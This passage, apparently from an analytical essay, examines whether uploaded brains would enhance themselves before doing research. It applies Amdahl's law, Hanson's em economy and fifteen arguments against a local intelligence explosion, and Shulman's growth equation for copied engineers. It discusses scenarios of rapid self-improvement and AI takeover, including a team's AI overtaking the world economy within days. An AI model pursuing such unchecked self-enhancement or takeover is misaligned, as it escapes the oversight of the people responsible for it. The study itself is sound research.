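- It can communicate with the outside world. While it waits for a reply it can work on something else, or slow itself down to normal speed.
- Its computer uses ordinary power stations and chip factories, whereas people in the chamber must bring their own food and power.
- Its operators can change it in ways that they couldn't change a person.
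- It doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its best years.

Communication becomes less useful as the speed-up rises, though. The table shows how long some common delays would last for an upload. The figures for medical research come from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*

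| Delay outside | At 365 times | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page takes 1 second to load | 6 minutes | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A colleague replies after a day | 1 year | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| A treatment takes 3 months to show its effect | 90 years | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| Peer review takes 17 weeks | 120 years | 330 years | 330,000 years |

An upload that experiences a 330-year wait for a review would need a lot of other work to do in the meantime, or a good reason to keep running fast. Self-enhancement could fill the time if the upload can do it without outside help, which would make it more attractive to a fast upload than to a slow one.

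### Amdahl's law

Gwern explains the chamber's limits with Amdahl's law, a 1967 formula about computers with many processors. Adding processors doesn't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence, so that part limits how fast the whole program can run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people who work with AI, treating human thought about unfamiliar problems as the part that stays slow.

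For an upload, the slow part is whatever has to happen in the outside world. Let f be the share of a project's time that this work takes at normal speed, and k the speed-up. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

Beyond a certain point, an upload gains much more by needing fewer experiments than by thinking faster. If f is 0.1 and k is 1,000, S is about 9.9. Raising k to a million brings S only to just under 10, its limit when f is 0.1. Halving f to 0.05, with k still at 1,000, nearly doubles S to about 19.6.

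Hebenstreit and colleagues give realistic values of f for biomedical research. They consider a three-year project with 24 months of mainly mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. If AI did the mental work 100 times faster, the project would still take 12.2 months. Making it 1,000 times faster would save only about another week. If AI did the mental work 100 times faster and robots did most of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including three months of waiting for cells or animals to grow or respond.

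The team also asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led. These took 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on mental work. The other 27% went to experiments, so even an infinitely fast thinker could speed up a project at most 3.7 times. The true limit is probably lower, because the team counts ethics approval and publication as mental work, though much of that time is spent waiting for other people. Peer reviewers, for example, spend about six hours on a paper in each round, but the process takes months.

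In mathematics f can be close to zero. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that a computer can hold the problem, the proposed solutions and the test of whether they work. One example is finding the largest network in which each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. Enthusiasts keep a table of the best known answers for 126 versions of this problem. In 2026 they recorded 192 improvements by early October, affecting 80 of the versions, as AI-assisted methods became common. DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the whole increase, since earlier records are incomplete, but the increase suggests how quickly a field can move when nobody has to wait for a laboratory.

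DeBardeleben also considers whether better reasoning could remove the other bottlenecks. It could help researchers choose experiments and interpret the results, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. An upload could therefore reduce f but usually not eliminate it. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the two kinds of work as one of the formula's assumptions, but a smarter upload might well change that split.

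An upload could also get around the limit by taking on more projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, which describes using extra processors to do more work in the same time instead of finishing one job sooner. An upload with a hundred projects could think about one while the experiments for the others were running. No single project would finish much sooner, but the upload would complete far more of them if it had enough laboratory space.

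Whether one upload would outpace human researchers depends on the field. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would have about as much thinking time as 1,000 people, far less than the world's millions of researchers have together. Its advantage would be greatest on problems in which each step depends on the one before, because those steps can't be done in parallel. In a laboratory science, it would still have to wait for experimental results.

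### When enhancing first pays

Enhancement that is certain to work saves time if it takes less than W(1 − 1/g) subjective years, where W is how long the research would otherwise take and g is how many times more productive the upload becomes. But enhancement might fail. Suppose that it succeeds with probability q, and that after a failure the upload returns to a backup of its old self and works at its old pace. If preparation takes p subjective years, enhancing first is then quicker on average when

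p < qW(1 − 1/g).

If W is 10 years, g is 2 and the chance of success is one half, preparation is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.5 years. Even if success made the upload infinitely productive, the limit would be five years.

The speed-up k matters if preparation and research depend on the outside world to different degrees. Suppose k is 1,000 and the ten years of research include two years of outside experiments. Also suppose enhancement takes 50 subjective years, always works and doubles the upload's productivity. The table compares four cases, with times in outside years.

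| Plan | Thinking | Outside work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the research immediately | 0.008 | 2 | 2.008 |
| Enhance first, then run the same experiments | 0.054 | 2 | 2.054 |
| Enhance first, then need only half the experiments | 0.054 | 1 | 1.054 |
| The same, but one of the 50 years of preparation is outside work | 0.053 | 2 | 2.053 |

Spending 50 subjective years preparing for ten years of research adds about 17 days of outside time if the upload needs the same experiments afterwards, and saves nearly a year if it needs half as many. That much preparation looks absurd if we count only subjective time.

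More generally, let x be the years of outside experiments in the original plan and s the share of them that a smarter upload could avoid. If enhancement is certain to work and needs nothing from outside, it saves outside time when

p < (W − x)(1 − 1/g) + kxs.

The last term matters most because it is multiplied by k. With the numbers above and s = 0.5, preparation could take up to 1,004 subjective years and still be worthwhile. Fifty years of preparation would break even if the upload avoided only 2.3% of its experiments.

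This is probably the best argument for enhancing first, but it holds only if greater intelligence reduces the need for experiments and enhancement requires very little outside work. Greater intelligence seems likely to reduce that need when researchers are choosing experiments badly, and less likely to when they are waiting for a result. The last row of the table shows that a single year of outside work during preparation would cancel the benefit, and an upload that had to wait for new recordings from living brains could easily need that long.

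The upload might be able to start the experiments immediately and enhance itself during the nearly 2,000 subjective years it would spend waiting for them. The main reason to enhance itself first would be that a smarter upload might choose different experiments.

Starting immediately takes eight subjective years of thinking, if the upload pauses during the experiments. Enhancing first takes 54, and so needs nearly seven times as much computing. Whoever pays for the computers might accept the extra expense if they are in a race, but not if they are on a tight budget.

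### How long preparation might take

Nobody has a good estimate of p. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* includes an excerpt from a workshop on intelligence explosions. Participants were confident about how fast AIs or groups of emulated brains would improve themselves, but they disagreed. Some expected the process to be too fast for society to adapt, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge.

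The best evidence on one part of the question, how quickly a digital mind could become an expert, is in Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). Sotala draws on research about human experts, who learn through practice to recognise what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next, but only if they find out how well they are doing. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often don't improve much, since each case is different and they may never learn the answer.

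Some of this feedback can come from records. Chess players spend more time studying old games, guessing each move and checking it, than playing against live opponents. Sotala thinks a digital mind could learn mathematics and software security in a similar way, with little need to interact with the outside world, though physics would probably require new experiments. He concludes that the need for interaction wouldn't necessarily slow learning much.

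The same research suggests that an upload trying to enhance itself would make some improvements much sooner than others. It could test each change to its memory within minutes, and would soon become good at making such changes. If it were trying to become a more original scientist, the feedback on every attempt would be slow and ambiguous, much as it is for the intelligence analyst.

Sotala also warns against assuming that better hardware would improve the mind running on it. Giving an emulated brain's computer more memory wouldn't increase the brain's working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Differences in working memory may depend on how well people ignore what is irrelevant, and therefore on the connections within their brains. Changing those connections would take research, which could be the longest part of the preparation.

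The table gives some rough possibilities, assuming that none of the work depends on the outside world.

| What preparation involves | Subjective years | Outside time at 1,000 times | Outside time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastering one existing field | 5 to 20 | 2 to 7 days | 3 to 11 minutes |
| A fifty-generation search, with all copies running at once | 50 | 18 days | 26 minutes |
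| Gwern's dozen doctorates, at five years each | 60 | 22 days | 32 minutes |
| Research that would take 500 people 20 years | 10,000 | 10 years | 4 days |

Mastering a field is only a first step, because it makes the upload better informed without changing its brain. If somebody has to work out how the brain produces thought, the last row may be closer to what enhancement requires. Preparation at a speed-up of 1,000 would then take a decade, giving biological researchers time to respond.

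Sotala became more cautious about timing. A 2016 draft of the paper said that an AI takeover within days or weeks remained plausible. The later version drops this claim and says that progress could be very fast if it came mostly from enlarging what already worked, without new ideas. An upload probably couldn't rely on enlargement, since just making a brain bigger may not make it much more intelligent.

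The paper also draws some evidence about g from a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the bottom quarter later earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter. In a group selected as the top one in 10,000, 19% did. This suggests that differences in ability still matter even among very able people, and that doubling an upload's productivity might not require a mind beyond the human range. But earning a patent is a crude measure of productivity, and the most talented people may also have had better opportunities.

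### A century alone

All the shorter estimates assume that an upload could work productively alone for decades. Gwern doubts that people in the chamber could. Researchers rely on others to tell them that an idea is wrong, or that another field solved the problem long ago. People are also worse at finding faults in their own arguments than in someone else's. A lone researcher can waste a month on a mistake that a colleague would notice immediately, and a group can waste longer if its members all think alike. Gwern thinks academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly achieve very little.

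DeBardeleben describes an AI experiment with a similar result, in which Pal and colleagues ran a system that builds a network of linked concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped taking it further from where it had started, although it kept adding concepts and finding connections between them. The system wasn't a person, so this is only weak evidence about uploads. But an upload could have the same trouble noticing that it had stopped making progress, especially if it was changing the mind it used to judge its work.

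Copies of the upload would provide company but not much independent criticism. DeBardeleben warns that agreement between several AI models doesn't show that an idea is sound if the models learned from the same data and fail in the same ways. Copies of one person would begin with identical memories and habits. They might disagree more after years apart, but they would probably still share many blind spots.

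The upload could also slow down regularly to talk to people outside. Suppose it prepares for 50 subjective years and, after each one, spends a day at normal speed discussing its work. At a speed-up of 1,000, these discussions lengthen the preparation from 18 days to 68, which seems worthwhile for fifty chances to catch a mistake. At a speed-up of a million, they lengthen it from 26 minutes to 50 days, so most of the benefit of the extra speed disappears. A day may also be too short for anyone to check a year's work. If the reviewers needed a month each time, the preparation would take more than four years at either speed.

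## Hanson's market, where uploads are sold as workers

A lone upload could choose its own projects but would have few critics. Robin Hanson instead expects firms to create many uploads to do paid work, which would give each upload much less choice. He first described this future in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He worked out how the first firms would behave in "Emulations Go Foom", a 2008 blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the resulting society in detail.

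### From the first upload to a labour market

An upload that costs more to run than a person earns, after allowing for its speed, has little commercial value. The exclusive right to make one that costs less would be worth many trillions of dollars. In the 2008 post, Hanson therefore expects dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. When one produced a sane and cooperative upload, its closest rival would probably be no more than about a year behind, because the news would attract enormous investment and the number of ways to emulate a brain is limited.

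The leading firm would then try to make its upload cheaper to run. Its engineers would simplify the model in many ways, checking that the upload stayed sane. Hanson expects them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings would be much harder to find. This is a kind of private preparation, but it lowers the cost of running the upload without making it smarter.

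Firms would start selling uploads once running one cost much less than paying a human in some profession. If a lawyer's work sells for $50 an hour, cutting the cost of an upload's work from $50 to $5 raises the hourly profit from nothing to $45, while another tenfold cut adds only $4.50. As long as the price stays high, a firm gains far more by selling its first cheap upload than by spending another year improving it in private. Hanson thinks firms could not resist the revenue, even if selling helped rivals learn their secrets.

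The 1994 essay explains how copying lowers wages, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether she has copies. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy's brain and body. She agrees to each new copy as long as she thinks it could repay the loan and still find life worth living, so she stops only when lawyers' wages have fallen too low for that. If even a few uploads reason like this, wages fall nearly to the lowest level any of them will accept, and copies of the upload who accepts that wage make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The same happens in other professions, because an upload can borrow money to learn a new trade and then copy itself.

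*The Age of Em* estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, and firms know 1,000 useful small changes to make to uploads' minds, almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Uploads on these wages don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds, but they work for half or more of their waking hours. Biological people can't compete with them for jobs, so they live on their investments.

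### Why most uploads do ordinary work

Somebody has to pay for an upload's computer for as long as the upload runs. Hanson says his conclusions hardly depend on whether the uploads are slaves, debtors or free workers who rent their hardware, because in each case their work has to cover the cost.

A free upload would find it hard to save for a long period of self-enhancement. If it earned four times its running costs and saved everything it could, it would have to work for about 17 subjective years to pay for 50 years off, ignoring interest. At 1.25 times its running costs, it would have to work for 200 years. Hanson expects an upload's mind to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, so it might never save enough.

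Low wages don't rule out self-enhancement, though. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and expects clans to pool their money and to train one member before copying it. A clan of a million could support one member for 50 years if each of the others contributed the cost of running itself for about 26 minutes. Mennen's search, which has a thousand copies working for 50 years, would take about 18 days' worth from each member. So a few uploads could work on enhancement while nearly all the others did ordinary jobs. Hanson expects firms to put their fastest uploads to work on better emulation software and better chips.

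This scenario has no intelligence explosion because Hanson expects firms to find the easy gains early, and most later progress to come from many small steps that firms learn from one another. In an interview excerpted in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, he says that uploads will eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, but he isn't sure this will make much difference.

This is partly an assumption. *The Age of Em* assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an upload's mind beyond a limited set of small changes, and the 1994 essay says that the upload era ends once people can modify minds substantially or build human-level AI at a competitive price. The scenario describes how uploads would live until somebody managed deeper self-enhancement, so it isn't evidence that such enhancement would fail.

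### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson expects the upload economy to double about once a month, compared with about every 15 years today. His two main reasons for this figure come from history and from factories.

For the historical estimate in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces. He replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of prehistoric population, which gave him 54 data points covering about two million years, and fitted a curve made up of three periods of steady growth.

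| Period | Doubling time | Faster than the previous period by |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times, compared with the growth of animal brains |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |
| Next, if the jump is similar | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About 140 to 250 times |

The economy has been doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3 because, in this model, the change from farming to industry is still going on. The last row is less precise than it looks. When Hanson fitted a simple sum of four exponential curves instead, the same method gave possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. He prefers the three-period model because it fits slightly better and avoids an extra period that he found hard to interpret.

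In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, Hanson says that growth 60 to 250 times faster would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. His range is about right only if the starting point is the 6.3 years in the earlier paper.

Others doubt that history came in separate periods. Open Philanthropy describes the same record as continual acceleration, in which the economy has generally taken less time to double as it has grown. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a detailed model of this history, thought the data were so poor that mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

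The estimate from factories is easier to check. *The Age of Em* says that today's factories take about one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own. It also mentions a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take about five weeks.

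Factories today can't make workers, which keeps the economy from doubling every month. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in human fertility, unless machines could replace human labour. In Hanson's economy, a factory makes the computer and an existing upload fills it with a trained copy. According to the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, growth comes more from the rising number of uploads than from innovation. The economy could therefore double every month without anyone in it becoming more intelligent.

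In a June 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this growth rate the book's "single craziest claim". He points out that hundreds of bottlenecks could slow the economy down, including zoning laws, natural resources and any crucial task that uploads do badly and people have to do instead. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the annual growth rate. His objection is like Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy, since a machine shop that can copy itself in a month still has to wait for land, power and planning permission. This is a good reason not to rely on the one-month figure.

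If Hanson is right about the speed of uploads, his scenario threatens the claim that they would enhance themselves first, but not the claim that they would leave biological researchers behind. He expects a typical upload to run about 1,000 times faster than a person, so it would experience about 83 years in one month. The whole era might last a year or two of outside time. Uploads could do ordinary work for a thousand subjective years before anyone learned to redesign a mind, while only one year passed outside.

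### The UberTool test

In 2008 Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, to test the idea of improving in private. The company has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep improving them, without sharing the improvements, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

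Hanson's nearest real example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have foreseen a technology so well, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

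Yudkowsky answered that the project would need to be a much bigger innovation than farming. He also thought that Engelbart failed where human brains had succeeded partly because Engelbart's tools did too little to help his team improve them. A self-enhancing upload differs from Engelbart's team because a successful change to its brain improves the inventor, rather than just saving the inventor some time as a computer mouse does.

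An investor would still want to know when the company should stop working in private and start selling. Suppose the business would be worth V if sales began today. Waiting another year pays only if next year's V, multiplied by the chance that no rival has made the technology worthless by then, is more than today's V plus a year's interest. With interest at 10% and a 50% chance of being overtaken, V has to grow by more than 120% in the year, because half of 2.2V is 1.1V. While running an upload still costs more than a worker's wages, V can rise from almost nothing, so private work makes sense. Once uploads can compete for jobs, self-enhancement would have to raise V by more than 120% a year to justify waiting. Once the upload economy was doubling every month, investors could double their money every month elsewhere, so V would have to grow faster than that.

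For an upload firm, the most persuasive evidence would be a series of completed improvements, each making the next one quicker to find. A single very clever upload would be much weaker evidence, because the easy gains might already be gone. The investor would also want to see the improvements work on tasks outside the laboratory, since a private project has no customers to discover its mistakes.

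A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* suggested conditions under which a firm should concentrate on productivity instead of growth. Two of these are that the firm is already large, so it can use each improvement widely, and that its methods are unusual, so nobody else has found the easy improvements. The first upload firm would have unusual methods but no large business, which is another reason to start selling. Carl Shulman replied to Hanson that a project could become large without customers by copying loyal engineers and having them all work on the emulation.

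### Fifteen reasons against a local explosion

In a "local" intelligence explosion, a small team and its AI find a series of powerful improvements and overtake the rest of the world's economy within days or months. Hanson compares this to a comic-book villain's plot. *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, objects that such an explosion is no stranger than Hanson's own forecast of an upload civilisation that appears and ends within a couple of years.

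The book also gives fifteen brief arguments against an intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites often support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests. The table groups the arguments by the evidence they rely on and keeps Hanson's numbers.

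| Evidence | Hanson's reasons |
|---|---|
| The history of AI | Overall design has made only a modest difference to performance (1). New designs are increasingly rare (2). Better algorithms seem to follow better hardware (3). |
| How minds work | A mass of good detail matters more than overall design (4). People are bad at most tasks that their ancestors didn't need (8). Many human biases are useful (9). Many parts of the brain contribute to each task, which explains why people who are good at one tend to be good at others (10). Very smart AI would still have biases (11). |
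| Human evolution | Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates (5). The difference at first allowed faster innovation, not better performance (6). Humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture (7). |
| The economics of research | Research isn't vastly underfunded (12). Most economic progress doesn't come from basic research (13). Most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses (14). Intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work (15). |

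The best argument for Hanson's view from the history of AI is that overall design has had only a modest effect, and the evidence since 2016 is mixed. Most large language models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Much of the later progress came from training similar networks with more data and computing power, which fits Hanson's view, but the transformer was itself a new design that mattered a great deal.

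Hanson also argued that uploads would come first because AI was progressing slowly. He had asked experts how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and *Book Review* reports that they typically said 5% to 10%. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. But according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to answering questions fluently by early 2023. AI has advanced much further since, so his forecast now looks badly wrong. This weakens his prediction of a labour market for uploads more than his case against a local explosion, because nobody will pay for an upload to do a job that other AI does more cheaply.

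The most important of the arguments about how minds work is that capable systems depend on a great mass of detail. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares intelligence to a large collection of tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, no single insight will transform an upload, but thousands of small improvements still could, and fast uploads could make them in little calendar time. So this argument counts more against a sudden breakthrough than against a long programme of improvements. Hanson also cites people's weakness at unfamiliar tasks as evidence that human intelligence isn't very general, but that point may favour enhancement, since Yudkowsky takes the same weakness as a sign of how much room there is for improvement.

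Hanson's strongest evolutionary argument is about culture. Humans may have overtaken other primates because they became just good enough at learning from one another. If so, a small change in the brain could have had an enormous effect once, but that wouldn't show that further changes would do the same. An upload already has human culture, so it can't gain that advantage again. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human level, but the human case does show that such thresholds can exist.

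Hanson's second explanation for the human lead is that chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans learned. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He expects upload firms' discoveries to leak in the same way. A firm that kept its discoveries secret would weaken this argument, at least while the secret lasted.

The last of the fifteen economic arguments matters most for an upload's choices. If intelligence were far more valuable in research than anywhere else, an owner with a slightly smarter upload should have it work on making the next one. But if intelligence is about equally valuable in law or management, the owner might as well sell the upload's services there. The study of gifted young people found that the most talented earned patents much more often, but it didn't show how much difference the same talent would make in other jobs. Wages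 don't settle the question either, because inventors usually receive only a small part of what their inventions are worth. A firm that used its discoveries only on its own uploads could keep more of that value.

Hanson's evidence about research funding is weaker. *Book Review* points out that one of the two works he cites is about government-funded crop research, and the returns may be quite different in computing. But a general limit on research seems likely. A speaker quoted by Epoch AI doubts that a sudden influx of researchers could speed up progress without limit, and gives the example of engineers trying to improve an assembly line. Copying uploads would cause such an influx. Making each upload smarter might help more, but past spending on human researchers is little evidence of whether it would.

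### Workers chosen for obedience

Caplan's most relevant criticism is of how Hanson predicts behaviour. Hanson often reasons that because uploads are copies of people, they will usually act as people usually do. But he also says that firms will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why firms wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. If firms did, ordinary human behaviour would be a poor guide to how uploads behave.

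Hanson allows for some of this. The uploads in *The Age of Em* are unusually conscientious and hard-working, and as early as 1994 he expected investors to lend to capable people with "extreme and pliable values". Those willing to work for the lowest wages would be copied most, so the values of the upload population could change quickly without anyone editing a mind. Caplan takes this reasoning further.

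A docile upload would be unlikely to enhance itself without permission but would probably do so if its owner ordered it to, so the owner's plans would matter more than the upload's wishes. Firms could make uploads only so docile, because some jobs need people who will argue with the boss, and designing better minds is probably one of them. Hanson also warned in the comments on Caplan's review that control isn't always easy, citing shareholders, who own companies but often have little say in how they are run.

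Owners might use threats as well. Hanson argues that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, because employers rarely use it today. Caplan replies that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and the fear of execution was a powerful motive. An upload that couldn't leave would be in their position, and its owner could force it to work on anything, including experiments on its own brain.

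*Book Review* suggests that owners would have gentler and more effective methods. They could imitate the effect of a stimulant in only the brain areas that control attention, or take over the circuits that make an activity feel rewarding. A lawyer altered this way would think about nothing but contracts. These changes would make an upload more profitable straight away and leave it with little desire to work on its own mind.

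## Shulman's project, where copied engineers improve the emulation

Hanson expects a firm to start selling uploads once running one costs much less than paying a worker. In his 2008 reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the firm would instead copy its own engineers and put the copies to work on the emulation software. He thought this was a better use of uploads than selling them.

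### Hardware instead of engineers

A billion-dollar emulation project might employ thousands of engineers. By the time it succeeds, they understand its design better than anyone outside, and new recruits would need time to catch up. Once running an upload of one of these engineers costs less than the engineer's salary, the project can expand by making copies, which already know the design. A copy can run fast while it learns something new, and the project can then copy the trained version, so its expansion is limited by the supply of computers rather than of experts.

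In this project the uploads improve themselves first, but an organisation makes that choice, so none of the engineers has to want a different mind. They were improving the emulation before they were scanned, and they continue that job afterwards. This removes much of the doubt that a lone upload would raise about what it would want to work on, though each engineer must still accept being one of many copies.

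### Cheaper uploads and smarter ones

Most of the improvements Shulman describes let the project run more engineers on the same computers. If each upload needs a thousandth of the computing power, the project can run a thousand times as many, or run the ones it has faster, but each is still only as intelligent as the person scanned.

In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make upload software a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads insane would also know how to upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, so the early efficiency gains would come from removing the excess.

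The 2008 roadmap's figures support Hanson. Replacing a model of each cell's currents and voltages with a simpler model of its spikes would cut the computing 10,000-fold, from 10²² operations per second to 10¹⁸. To test the simpler model, engineers only have to check that the upload still behaves as it did before, whereas they have no such original to compare it with when they try to make an upload smarter.

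Shulman's route to greater intelligence is less direct. He asked Hanson to imagine studying AI for a hundred subjective years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each run a thousand times faster than a person. He argued that the copies could surely build a superhuman AI within a month, especially if they could experiment on working emulations to learn how minds work. They would have about 83 million subjective years between them in that month, so they would probably learn a great deal. But the example assumes that the project has already solved its hardware problem. A million copies at that speed need as much hardware as a billion at normal speed, and fitting a century of study into eight hours means running about 110,000 times faster than a person.

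### The growth equation

Shulman describes his model of the project in words. As an equation, it is

ds/dt = h · e(s).

Here s is the number of researcher-years that people and uploads have spent improving the emulation so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of uploads that one unit of hardware can run. The workforce is h · e, so each year adds that many researcher-years to s. Research reduces the hardware each upload needs, so e rises and the workforce grows even if h stays the same.

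The outcome depends on how quickly e rises with s. Suppose e is proportional to s^a. Doubling the total research then multiplies the number of uploads each computer can run by about 1.4 if a is 0.5, by 2 if a is 1, and by about 2.8 if a is 1.5.

Let the project start with 1,000 researcher-years behind it and a workforce that adds 1,000 more in the first year at its initial size. If x is s divided by 1,000 and t is the time in years, the solution is

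x^(1−a) = 1 + (1 − a)t,

or x = exp(t) when a is exactly 1.

| a | First doubling of s | Second doubling of s | Time until uploads are 1,000 times cheaper | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 2,000 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 1.8 years | 66 days |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get longer if a is less than 1, stay the same length if a equals 1, and get shorter if a is greater than 1. When a is 1.5, they shorten so quickly that s becomes infinite after two years.

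No real project would reach that point, because running an upload always takes some computation. If the computation needed per upload could fall at most a thousandfold, the project would hit the limit after 1.8 years. It would then have a workforce of a million on hardware that could at first run only a thousand, and could grow further only by getting more computers.

### What ten times the hardware would do

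Shulman says that steady doubling requires e to be a very specific function of s, and a different function for each value of h. With much less hardware, he says, progress would be very slow, and with ten times as much there would be an "immediate explosion of improvement in software".

His equation doesn't quite support this. Steady doubling happens whenever e is proportional to s, whatever h is. The required function depends on h only if the doubling time is fixed in advance. Otherwise, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast. If a is 1, s doubles every 25 days instead of every eight months. Many people would call that an explosion, but each doubling still takes as long as the last.

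If a is 0.5, the larger project also slows down. It starts out growing ten times as fast as the smaller project, but after 1.8 years its growth rate has fallen to the smaller project's starting rate. By then it has used up a hundred times as much research.

Shulman's equation has no threshold for hardware, and Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile helps to show why. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Its reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced through further fissions. With k below 1 the reaction died down, and at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes. Adding uranium raised k because fewer neutrons escaped before hitting another atom. Hardware would have a similar threshold if knowledge could be lost, for example by going out of date, because a small project might then lose knowledge faster than it gained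 any. Shulman's equation doesn't include any such loss.

A project that would slow down on fixed hardware could speed up if its hardware also grew. When a is 0.5, hardware that grows with the square root of s is enough for steady doubling. If hardware grows in direct proportion to s, the project follows the same path as one with an a of 1.5 and fixed hardware, and s diverges after two years. Hardware could grow this fast if the project sold a fixed share of its uploads' work and spent the money on chips, as long as wages and chip prices stayed the same. But a project on this scale would push wages down and chip prices up.

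Another possibility is that e rises unevenly. A project might make slow progress for years until one discovery makes many others easy, and extra hardware would bring that discovery sooner. Shulman doesn't rule this out, but Hanson expects the easy savings to come first, in which case extra hardware would mostly use them up faster.

Faster progress may be enough if a rival is close behind. In one year, the original project cuts the computing each upload needs by a factor of 1.5 if a is 0.5, 2.7 if a is 1, and 8 if a is 1.5. With ten times the hardware, the factor is 6 if a is 0.5 and about 22,000 if a is 1. If a is 1.5, the project reaches whatever limit there is within 73 days. A tenfold hardware advantage would therefore make a year's lead useful when a is 0.5, and probably decisive when a is 1 or more.

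### Too many engineers at once

The equation assumes that a million engineers get a thousand times as much done as a thousand engineers. They probably wouldn't, because many of them would try the same ideas or wait for one another's results. A simple correction is

ds/dt = (h · e)^λ,

where λ is less than 1 and s counts only research that doesn't duplicate other work. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 in their model of AI research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), while noting that they know of no good evidence for the value.

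With this correction, a workforce a thousand times larger makes progress only 63 times as fast, and ten times the hardware speeds up progress by a factor of four instead of ten. Progress accelerates only if λ times a is greater than 1, so a must be above about 1.7. A project with an a of 1.5, which would diverge in two years without the correction, gradually slows down.

An upload project can partly get round this by using its hardware to run uploads faster instead of running more of them. Davidson and Houlden treat extra speed as more useful than extra copies, since one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. With their typical values, replacing each researcher with 900 copies at normal speed would make software progress about 8 times as fast. Thirty copies at 30 times normal speed would make it 15 times as fast, and one copy at 900 times normal speed would make it 30 times as fast.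 All three options need about the same amount of hardware, if the hardware an upload needs rises in proportion to its speed.

None of them comes close to a 900-fold improvement, because the researchers also need computers for experiments and the model keeps that supply fixed. Shulman's engineers would have the same problem. To test an emulation that needs less computing power, they would have to run it long enough to see whether the upload stays sane, and the computers running the test can't run engineers at the same time.

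### What AI research suggests about returns

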